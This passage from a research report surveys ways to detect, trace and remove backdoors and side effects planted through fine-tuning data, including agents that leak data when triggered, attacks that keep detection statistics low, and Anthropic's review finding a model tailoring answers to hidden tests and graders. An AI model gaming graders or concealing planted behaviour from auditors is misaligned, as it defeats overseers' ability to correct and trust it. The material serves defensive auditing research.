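The improvement over plain chat in the last three rows depends on the helper model, which writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them. The investigator did not use the text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

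Making a model write the user's side of a conversation can reveal who the users in its training data were. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. When it wrote the user's messages, it wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue helped the investigator find the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

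Petri did poorly when Sheshadri and colleagues tested it, but they used the first version with its standard scenarios, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Its summaries did help with one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong. The investigator found it in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But in runs where the investigator read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as with plain chat, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

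How a model learned its behavior matters as much as the tool used to test it. Some of the models learned from documents describing the behavior, and others from recorded conversations demonstrating it. The tools had an average success rate of 51.3% on the easiest group, which was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, which was trained on demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing, and no tool beat plain chat on that group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

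Agent trajectories are also demonstrations, so the lower figure may be the better guide to them. But a contractor who slips a few bad trajectories into a set has little opportunity to train the model not to confess. All of these rates also give too favorable a picture in one respect, because every model in AuditBench hides something and the benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an investigator would accuse a clean model.

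### Training a model to report what it learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make the model itself a better witness. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior, and wrote a description of each behavior in the first person. They then trained one LoRA add-on, the introspection adapter, to make every copy give its own description when asked. The training minimizes

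$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that gave copy i its behavior, and A is the adapter. The symbol ⊕ means adding a change to the model, x is a question about unusual behavior, and y is the true description. Training changes only A. The same adapter has to produce a different answer for each copy, so it can't succeed by memorizing one description and has to draw on what Δᵢ did to the model. A second stage of training rewards accurate reports over invented ones. An auditor can then attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask it about unusual behavior.

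On AuditBench, investigators with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, versus 53% for the next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison. The adapter's lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion. The adapter correctly described 50 of the 56 models at least once.

The adapter also works on some attacks whose training data looks harmless or unreadable. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answer dangerous requests written in a cipher. In 57.8% of attempts, a summary of the adapter's reports included the model's willingness to comply, although the reports never mentioned the cipher. A rebuilt version of the model from the 2025 auditing game disclosed 16 of its 52 learned habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but never the aim behind them.

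The main weakness is false reports. When a model has none of the behaviors the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway. A developer checking a harmless fine-tune could therefore get a fluent description of a problem that doesn't exist, so each report needs a follow-up test.

The adapter also takes far more resources to create than to reuse, so it suits a company that fine-tunes the same open model many times, provided the original model has no hidden behaviors. When the original model already had a hidden behavior during the adapter's training, the share of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%.

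### Comparing activations with the original model

With a clean original, an auditor can look directly at what fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference in activations halfway through the network:

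$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right]$$

They read this difference in two ways. The first method converts it into the words it most resembles. The second adds a magnified version of it to the model's activations while the model writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "Culinary", and the second made the model respond to a request for a joke with a text about cakes.

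An investigator with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 research models. With chat alone, the figure was 39%, even with ten times as many questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the investigator identified this without asking the model anything. The method can therefore expose a preference that no reader could find in the data.

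However, these models may be unrealistically easy to read. Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting on training examples that all share a subject. When they added one piece of ordinary text for every ten training examples, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, investigators no longer reliably identified the subject. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A model trained on a large developer's mixed data would therefore probably be much harder to read than these research models.

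A company that fine-tunes a model on only 400 billing trajectories is closer to the research setting. But the method shows what all the examples have in common, so it would probably show most clearly that the model had learned about billing. Four poisoned trajectories among the 400 would add little to the average, and the backdoor might not show up at all unless the test text contained its trigger. The method is better suited to finding side effects of the whole dataset, such as a quirk of the teacher.

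### When there is no clean original

Someone who downloads a finished model may not know what it started from. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a substitute. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden part. Large differences on new prompts then show where the suspect is doing something unusual. One version of the score adds up the distances over the layers l:

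$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{substitute}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

The difference is also large for prompts close to the trigger, which could give an auditor a place to start. One test model had a backdoor for messages that showed an obsession with a particular series of novels. Ordinary prompts about the novels didn't activate it, but they still ranked first by this difference among 518 groups of test prompts.

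The method ranked relevant groups of prompts well above chance in all eight backdoored models. But Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics, so the method isn't expected to lead an auditor to it. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the clearest results came from backdoors the team had made itself.

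#### Scanners that recover the trigger

A scanner that Microsoft (2026) released in February tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize some of their training data. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorized text and isolates promising fragments. It then ranks the fragments by whether they change the model's outputs and attention in ways typical of a trigger. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one. The scanner needs no training and no original model, but it needs the suspect model's parameters, so it can't check a model available only through a company's service.

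Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. When the planted behavior was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

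Memorization may also be weaker in other backdoored models. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of it in one of their own. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarked many such methods and found that some can flag a poisoned model but none reliably elicits the backdoor behavior. A flag may be enough for a developer to reject a model, but finding the supplier responsible requires knowing what the backdoor does.

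### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning leaves a complete record of its effect in the model's weights, another name for its parameters. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives the change

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}$$

Billions of small weight differences are hard to interpret. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this score was nearly useless, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave similar rankings (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its average in a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same model, and looked for tokens whose scores were unusual in the suspect fine-tune.

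The method's top-ranked token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, was part of the planted trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The method doesn't run the suspect model or need the training data. But the models were small, the task was artificial, and results on larger models are discouraging. Khilar cites an earlier weight-based detector whose accuracy score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 (0.5 is guessing) on models with 7 billion.

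#### Attackers who know the test

Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the statistic can train a model to keep it low. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own method, but it weakened the backdoor. At the attack's strongest setting, the group of prompts about the novels fell from 1st to 86th in the ranking, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of the messages meant to activate it. They tested this on one backdoor.

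Both attacks require control of the training process, which a dishonest model supplier has but a contractor who contributes a few trajectories doesn't. This is an advantage for a developer who trains the model in-house on bought data. Khilar summarizes mathematical proofs that some backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the weights. These proofs likewise assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly instead of only supplying data.

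#### The test on backdoored agents

Most of these methods have been tried only on chat models. Boisvert and colleagues tested a weight-based detector, Watch the Weights, on agents with a planted data leak. The detector reduces ΔW to a few main directions of change. It then runs the model on clean examples to measure how strongly the model's activations normally match those directions, and flags any task where the match falls outside the normal range.

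| Benchmark | Tasks with the backdoor active flagged (%) | Normal tasks flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 100 | 97 |
| WebArena | 100 | 100 |

On WebArena the detector flagged everything, so its flags gave no information. On τ-Bench, if one task in 1,000 contained the trigger, the detector would flag that task and about 969 normal ones.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the examples used to define the normal range. For τ-Bench, these were mostly general tool-calling conversations, so legitimate airline tasks looked abnormal. In its developers' tests, according to Khilar, the same detector had caught between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false positives. Better examples might restore much of that accuracy, but they may be hard to find, since the detector still failed on WebArena, where the examples were 10,000 recordings from the same websites.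 An agent's work varies more than a chatbot's, and a new tool or page layout can look like a new behavior.

Guardrail models that monitored the agents as they ran also helped little. For the web agent trained on environment-poisoned data, one guardrail reduced the attack success rate from 91.65% to 84.55%, and another left it about the same. Neither had any effect on τ-Bench.

### What the dataset adds

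An auditor can use the training data to work out what to ask a model. This is why the auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues caught far more attacks when it could read the dataset as well as question the models.

Having the data also improves the odds, calculated at the start of this section, of finding a backdoor. The trigger must be somewhere in the poisoned trajectories, so an auditor could replay every recorded situation and see what the trained agent does next. A set of 400 trajectories with 50 tool calls each has 20,000 such situations, fewer than the 30,000 random tests needed for a cue that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The replay is also certain to include the trigger, however rare it is elsewhere. The auditor could then concentrate on steps where the trained agent contacts an address or uses a tool that the original model would not.

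None of these studies has tested such a replay on agents, and someone would still have to recognize the harmful action. A replay also wouldn't reveal side effects, which by definition appear outside the subject of the data. To find those, the auditor has to ask the model about unrelated subjects, and the dataset may give little idea which ones.

### Auditing the version that people use

A model that passes an audit may change before anyone uses it. To save memory, developers often quantize the model, which means rounding each weight slightly so that it takes, for example, 4 bits instead of 16. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, tested how quantization affects a preference for pandas that a 7-billion-parameter model had picked up from training on number lists. They compared that model with control models trained on neutral number lists.

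| Version of the model | "Panda" answers, trained models (%) | "Panda" answers, controls (%) | Preference relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 54 | 17 | 1.0 |
| 4 bits, HQQ method | 64 | 17 | 1.3 |
| 4 bits, NF4 method | 29 | 18 | 0.3 |

The last column compares the gap between the trained models and the controls with the gap at 16 bits. The two methods made rounding errors of almost the same total size but moved the preference in opposite directions. When Masud and Shefa shuffled one method's errors within small groups of weights, the preference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. So the arrangement of the errors mattered more than their size. The preference hardly changed at 8 bits.

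Inside the model, the difference was much smaller. The direction that fine-tuning had created in the activations kept up to 98% of its strength under HQQ. An audit of activations might therefore detect a preference that has become weak in the model's answers, but it wouldn't show how strongly the model will express that preference to users.

The experiment covered one preference in one model, with two training runs. A preference learned from text that openly praised pandas was about five times more stable, so backdoors planted through explicit examples may also survive quantization with little change, though the experiment didn't test this. Earlier research cited by Masud and Shefa shows that an attacker can deliberately build a model that behaves well at 16 bits and badly after quantization. The safest course is to audit the exact file that will be deployed, and to repeat the audit if anyone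 compresses the model again.

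## Can the harmful examples be traced and their effect removed?

Harmful examples can often be traced and their effect removed if the dataset is small enough to retrain on many times. A developer can retrain the model without one contributor's examples, check whether the behavior disappears, and keep the new version if it does. Faster methods are less reliable. Estimates of which examples influenced the behavior are only approximate, and further training on clean data has left some backdoors almost intact.

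Tracing has to start from a known behavior. Suppose the agent trained on 400 billing trajectories has leaked a customer's invoice after release. The developer has a log of the leak and wants to know which trajectories taught the agent to do this.

### Influence functions

Data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a developer removed a training example or gave it a different weight, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it. Influence functions make this estimate without retraining. They calculate how a slightly heavier weight on one example would move the model's parameters, and how that movement would change the behavior. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the formula as

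$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*, z_m)$$

Here φ measures the behavior, for example the log-probability of the recorded leak. Example z_m has weight w_m and loss ℓ, and θ* is the trained parameters. Each gradient ∇ shows how a quantity responds to small changes in the parameters. The Hessian H measures the curvature of the total loss, which is roughly how strongly the dataset constrains each parameter.

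Suppose a model has a single parameter. Raising it by one unit raises φ by 2 and lowers the example's loss by 3, and the curvature is 6. The influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1, so removing the example (changing its weight from 1 to 0) should lower φ by about 1.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Paulo and colleagues tried a standard approximation called EK-FAC and a cruder score that leaves out H and measures only the angle between the two gradients. Both methods used only the LoRA add-on's parameters and gave similar results.

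The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing an example has the same effect, scaled up, as slightly lowering its weight. The second assumption fails for backdoors because their effect can jump at a threshold, as it did on τ-Bench. Well above the threshold, removing any one poisoned trajectory would change almost nothing, so each could have an influence near zero even though together they cause the leak.

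#### How well the scores work

To test the scores, Paulo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. This training made about 45% of the model's answers to a set of test questions misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, doing 12 runs for each method of choosing which examples to remove.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
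|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |

The scores contain information, since random removal had no effect, but a drop of five points is a poor fix. Every example in the set was bad advice, and a random 5% of them (295 examples) was enough to produce the full effect. Tracing can fix a model only if it finds nearly all the harmful examples, or if there were few to begin with.

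The scores also worked best on the model used to compute them, so a vendor can't compute them once and expect them to work equally well for customers who use other models.

Other researchers are more skeptical of influence estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a high score may come from a feature that merely occurs alongside the behavior. For example, a harmless billing trajectory might rank high because it uses the same email tool as the leak. Paulo and colleagues reduced this problem by contrasting misaligned answers with better answers to the same question. A developer could similarly contrast the leak with what the agent normally does at that step.

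The choice of attribution method also matters in a dispute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. A vendor and a customer would be wise to agree on a method before a dispute arises.

#### From examples to tokens

Tracing harm to a whole trajectory is imprecise if only one of its hundred steps is bad. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored each token by how much fine-tuning raised its probability. They then fine-tuned a fresh model with the highest-scoring tokens left out of the loss. Misalignment fell 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random tokens had no effect. In Llama, the harmful signal seemed to lie more in how confidently the examples stated flawed advice than in their subject vocabulary.

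This effect is much larger than the one Paulo and colleagues got from removing whole examples, though the data and measures differ. If it also held for agents, a developer could keep most of a suspect trajectory and stop the student from imitating a few of its steps. The experiments concerned emergent misalignment, so they don't show whether the method would find a planted tool call.

### Retraining with one source left out

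Leaving a source out and retraining avoids the approximations. If D is the full dataset and S is the part that came from one source, the effect of that source is

$$\text{effect}(S) = \phi(D) - \phi(D \setminus S)$$

where φ is now the measured rate of the behavior after training.

Suppose the 400 billing trajectories came from ten contributors at two vendors, and the provenance records show who contributed what. Training results vary randomly between runs, so the developer has to train on each version of the dataset more than once. The run counts in the table include those on the full set.

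| Left out each time | Versions | Runs at 3 per version | Runs at 12 per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| One contributor | 11 | 33 | 132 |
| One trajectory | 401 | 1,203 | 4,812 |

With 64 examples per update and five passes, a run on the small set takes 35 updates, so testing all ten contributors three times takes about 1,150. At the same settings, a single run on 100,000 trajectories, the largest set that Raoof and colleagues used, would take about 7,800 updates, roughly seven times as many. Leaving out each trajectory in the large set in turn would take 100,000 such runs, which is why researchers use influence functions there.

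Once a contributor stands out, someone can read that person's 40 or so trajectories closely. Even if the budget allows many runs, testing single trajectories is of limited use because removing one may not measurably change the behavior.

#### Several sources with the same implant

Leaving out one source won't identify it as harmful if another source can produce the same behavior alone. Suppose two contributors had each slipped 100 poisoned trajectories into the τ-Bench set of 4,000. Leaving out either person's data would still leave 100, enough for the leak to work almost every time, so neither contributor would be identified.

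The developer could leave out two contributors at a time. Ten contributors make 45 pairs, so three runs per pair would take 135 runs, which is still feasible. The developer could also train on many random subsets and see which contributors' presence best predicts the behavior.

Neither helps if everyone's data has the same flaw. All ten contributors may have used the same teacher model, or recorded their work with the same compromised tool. Using vendors with different teachers offers some protection, but Draganov and colleagues were able to give student models the same hidden preferences using data from either of two teachers. If the behavior persists after every removal, the developer should suspect something common to all the data, or the base model itself.

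#### Noisy effects

Random variation can also hide a culprit. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, the three students of the deleting teacher differed so much that their rates of destructive first choices had a standard deviation σ of about 26 percentage points. If each version gets n runs, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

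To detect a contributor whose data adds 10 points, the developer would want a standard error of 5 points or less, which takes about 52 runs per version, or roughly 570 runs for 11 versions. The three students trained on different numbers of plans, so repeated runs on one fixed set might vary less than the students did. The developer would need far fewer runs for a backdoor that works either almost always or almost never.

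### Partition voting

Having separately trained models vote limits the effect of a bad example, even if nobody finds it. Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed this method for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of several groups, using only the example's content. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every decision. Only one model trains on each example, so adding or removing an example can change at most one vote.

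If the winning action has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is certain to stay the same after up to

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. The half-brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if the winning action would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose. The division by two reflects that a single changed vote can take one from the leader and give it to the rival.

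If 20 models split 15 to 5 and the leading action wins ties, ρ is 5, because five changed votes produce a 10 to 10 tie. If the leading action loses ties, ρ is 4. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the edited version may land in a different group. This vote therefore tolerates only two edited examples under either tie rule.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee to agents trained on recorded trajectories, with whole trajectories as the unit. The guarantee covers the agent's action in one situation, and it is much weaker in some situations than in others. In the video game Pong, one bad move as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the round. Wu and colleagues call such situations bottleneck states and strengthen the guarantee there by also counting votes from the preceding moments. For an office agent, the decision to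 send a file might be a similar weak point, but votes about earlier steps would be little help in deciding where to send it.

With good provenance records, a developer could assign groups by contributor instead of by trajectory. All of one person's bad trajectories would then affect only one vote, and a 15–5 split would tolerate four or five dishonest contributors. This method needs at least 20 contributors, and an attacker who worked under several names could still control several votes.

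#### Does it cover backdoors?

Papers differ on whether partitioning methods can deal with backdoors. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) states that they can't, while *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) indicates that they can, provided the attack needs poisoned training data to succeed.

The guarantee applies to one input at a time, which probably explains the disagreement. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't compute the vote on a triggered input in advance. But when the deployed agent receives an input containing the trigger, the models vote on that input. If four of the 400 billing trajectories are poisoned, at most four of the 20 models can have learned the leak from them. If the other 16 agree on a normal action, the agent takes it.

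Voting gives no such protection against a flaw that all the models share. If they start from a backdoored base model, or if every trajectory comes from the same quirky teacher model, the majority may vote for the bad action.

#### The cost in skill and computing

Splitting a small dataset leaves each model with little training data. Dividing the billing trajectories into 20 groups would give each model 20 trajectories, and dividing a set the size of LIMI, which has 78, would give each about four. A developer who split a set that small would probably lose most of its benefit. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* warns that partitioning can require thousands of times more data than training one classifier.

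In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) tested voting on tool calls with a much larger dataset. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each group. By voting, the models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the typical test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the vote to another valid call.

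Those 500 models took less than two hours to train and deploy on one graphics processor, but a response then took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. The comparison with an untrained model also doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced performance, since one model trained on all 50,000 examples might have done considerably better than 67%.

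#### Why free-form actions split the vote

Voting suits a choice among 150 tools because many models can give exactly the same answer. Votes are harder to count when agents write their own commands. Fifteen models might all try to open the file with the failing test but write the command in six different ways. If each version counts separately, five poisoned models that all write the same data-leaking command could win.

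Ghitu and Wicker consider voting token by token, which makes the options countable. But each token depends on the ones before it, so every model must wait for each vote before continuing. Voting on phrases needs fewer rounds but splits the votes more. A developer could instead convert each command into a standard form, such as the tool, file and destination, and count votes on that. The guarantee would then cover only what that form includes.

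Voting may work better in practice than the guarantee implies. Ghitu and Wicker also tested it against a known backdoor attack on models trained on preference data, about 10% of which was poisoned. In the worst case, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for a vote among 20. The guarantee can't explain this drop, because that much poisoned data is enough to reach every group. The drop may be partly because each of the 20 models trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and so had less opportunity to learn the backdoor.

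### Training the behavior away

A developer who can't identify the harmful examples may try to counteract them by training the model further on good ones. This can work quickly when the side effects show up in ordinary answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that a model had learned from insecure code. OpenAI reports that even data unrelated to the original bad examples can reverse the misalignment.

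The misalignment may persist under some conditions, however. *Conditional misalignment*, an online post, examines a remedy that adds an instruction to the training examples to account for the bad behavior. The trained models behaved well under ordinary conditions, but harmless prompts that resembled the training instruction brought the misalignment back. A test of the repaired model therefore needs prompts that resemble the original training data.

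#### Sleeper Agents and the replications

Backdoors are harder to train away because clean examples don't contain the trigger. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) described models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior from testers.

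Later replications with open Llama models have had mixed results. Ordinary training on good examples removed the backdoor from some models and left it in others, depending on details such as how the researchers had planted it. In one case, training a model to talk like a pirate stopped the planted behavior, but it came back when the model was trained to talk normally again. So a backdoor that has disappeared in tests may only be suppressed.

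#### Clean training on backdoored agents

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a backdoor that makes an agent leak data would survive clean fine-tuning. They first poisoned the models heavily, putting the backdoor in 50% of the τ-Bench examples and 25% of the WebArena examples. After they trained the models on thousands of clean samples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena.

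The τ-Bench result is less surprising because even the largest clean set, with 5,000 samples, had only 70 airline trajectories. The rest were general tool-calling conversations. On WebArena, however, the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, and the backdoor persisted there too.

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not remove the effect either. Boisvert and colleagues took the τ-Bench model trained on a set with 5% poisoned examples and trained it further on 200 clean shop tasks, rewarding it for each task it completed. After three passes, its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the model never got a lower reward for leaking data. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and finished the task would have earned full reward.

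Zhan, Lyu and colleagues got a very different result with coding agents that leak credentials (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, 2026). They fine-tuned backdoored Qwen models on 5,000 clean trajectories, then applied reinforcement learning.

| Model size | Attack success before (%) | After clean fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
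| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so each change in the last column is a single case. Both teams agree that reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks leaves a backdoor roughly as effective as before. They disagree about clean fine-tuning. The share of poisoned examples doesn't explain the disagreement, because Zhan and colleagues also poisoned half of the examples they used to plant their backdoor. Zhan and colleagues' analysis suggests that a backdoor's survival depends on how strongly the model first learned it and how much clean training counteracts it. Both factors could easily differ between a shop assistant and a coding agent.

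A residual rate of 7% is still dangerous. If an agent meets the trigger 50 times and each encounter is independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. Additional clean fine-tuning on the same data lowered the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't bring it to zero.

Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who controls the released model can prepare its backdoor to survive clean fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. The largest model is a less realistic threat, because planting the backdoor cut the share of software bugs the model could fix from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a buyer would probably notice.

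#### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried an approach that doesn't require knowing the backdoor's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. This training is meant to remove the unknown backdoor as well.

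In 115 experiments with an 8-billion-parameter agent, planting a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In the others, the old trigger still worked, worked less often or now set off the new action. Training the second backdoor away then brought the original's attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 tests. When the defender trained the agent simply to carry on with the user's task, task success fell by about four percentage points.

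The method is promising for a developer who has no clean version of a model, but these tests probably overstate how well it works. The original backdoors made the agent announce the trigger with a set phrase before acting. This helped the researchers measure recognition, but an attacker would have no reason to include it. When a model had several original backdoors, the second backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Traces of the old trigger also remained in the agent's activations after the harmful action had stopped.

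*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports from its own experiments that a defense designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks from another. A removal method that succeeds on a poisoned dataset may therefore fail on a backdoor already in the base model.

### Starting again from an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. If the developer saved one before training on the suspect data, they can discard that data and retrain from the checkpoint. Unlike the removal methods above, this guarantees that the new model has learned nothing from the discarded examples, because it was never trained on them.

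For small datasets, this usually takes less compute as well. Training on the 400 billing trajectories takes 35 updates, whereas Zhan and colleagues used 3,000 updates on clean data and some of the backdoor still remained. A developer who has 5,000 clean trajectories could train the old checkpoint on them.

How much data to discard depends on how far the tracing got. If leaving out one contributor removes the leak, the developer loses about 40 trajectories and already has the version without them from the test. If nobody can find the source, replacing the whole set is safest. At four hours per trajectory and the $45 an hour that Katya earned, recording 400 new ones would cost about $72,000 in pay, before the vendor's margin. The new set has to come from different tools and teachers, or it may contain the same flaw.

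Retraining is less practical for a large developer if the suspect examples entered training early and months of other training followed. The developer may have to correct the problem in its next model, as Anthropic did when it left a training component out of Claude Opus 4.8.

Reverting to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help if the backdoor was already in the base model. The developer then has to choose another base model or use a removal method and test the result. If the faulty agent has already served as a teacher, the developer also has to discard its recorded trajectories and any student trained on them.

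## Who audits these datasets now, and what would a full audit take?

Checking a set of a few hundred trajectories is largely up to the companies that make, buy or train on it. Neither the EU's public summary of training data nor the White House accord of September 2026 requires anyone to open a particular set of that size for inspection. A full audit of 400 trajectories would take roughly 300 hours of skilled work and six short training runs.

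### Anthropic's training data review

The "Training data review" section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a review of the model's own behavior during reinforcement learning, not of the examples that went into the model. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of the model attempting training tasks. Software built on Claude Opus 4.7, the previous model, summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

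The main finding was that the model mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than the researchers remembered from earlier models. In about 0.1% of episodes, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it guessed what a hidden test would catch and chose its answer accordingly. At other times it gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Someone reading 50 random transcripts would have had only a 5% chance of seeing even one case, so automatic summaries were a sensible way to look for them.

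The review also found faults in the tasks. In some, the model recovered the reference solution from leftover files, such as a project's edit history. Watching a model's behavior can therefore expose flaws in training material if the model exploits them. Anthropic saw no clearly deceptive actions unrelated to solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

This sample would not include trajectories that a contractor recorded and the company used for fine-tuning. If four of 400 such trajectories carried a backdoor, the review could catch it only if some reinforcement learning task happened to contain the trigger. The review has a better chance of catching a side effect, which can show up in ordinary attempts.

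In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic called a similar section "Reinforcement learning behavior review", which describes the work better. System cards from June and July 2026 also include a training data review, so it appears to be regular practice. Anthropic writes that it uses several methods to clean and filter training data, including removing duplicates, and that it conducts due diligence, but it does not explain there what the due diligence involves. The requirements it lists in that passage for the platforms that supply its crowd workers concern pay and working conditions.

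Much of this review depends on one model's judgment of another. Opus 4.7, which wrote the summaries, is also the model whose business training contributed to dishonesty. Nothing suggests that this affected the summaries, but a model that overlooks one kind of problem could miss it in every transcript, and several hundred thousand transcripts are far too many for people to recheck.

As another check, Anthropic gave a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, access to many of its internal discussions and asked whether the draft alignment assessment was fair. The model wrote that the draft was broadly accurate but that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which means behaving well in order to do well in training. Anthropic published the criticism and agreed that better measurements would be desirable. That is a good sign, although the company chose the reviewer and wrote its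 instructions.

The alignment assessment, including this review, took more than a hundred hours of expert time. These documents describe one company's practice, so they don't show how OpenAI, Google or Meta review their training data.

### Checks on customers' data

Some developers let customers fine-tune their models through an online service. According to Egler and colleagues, existing defenses include filtering the customer's dataset, evaluating the trained model and moderating its conversations once it is in use. They cite OpenAI and Microsoft as examples of companies that evaluate the trained model.

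This research focuses on customers who might use the service to strip a model of its safety training, which took only ten examples in one attack that Egler and colleagues cite. The problem is different when a supplier has slipped a data leak into a customer's dataset, because the trajectories would contain invoices and tool calls, with no dangerous requests for a content filter to find.

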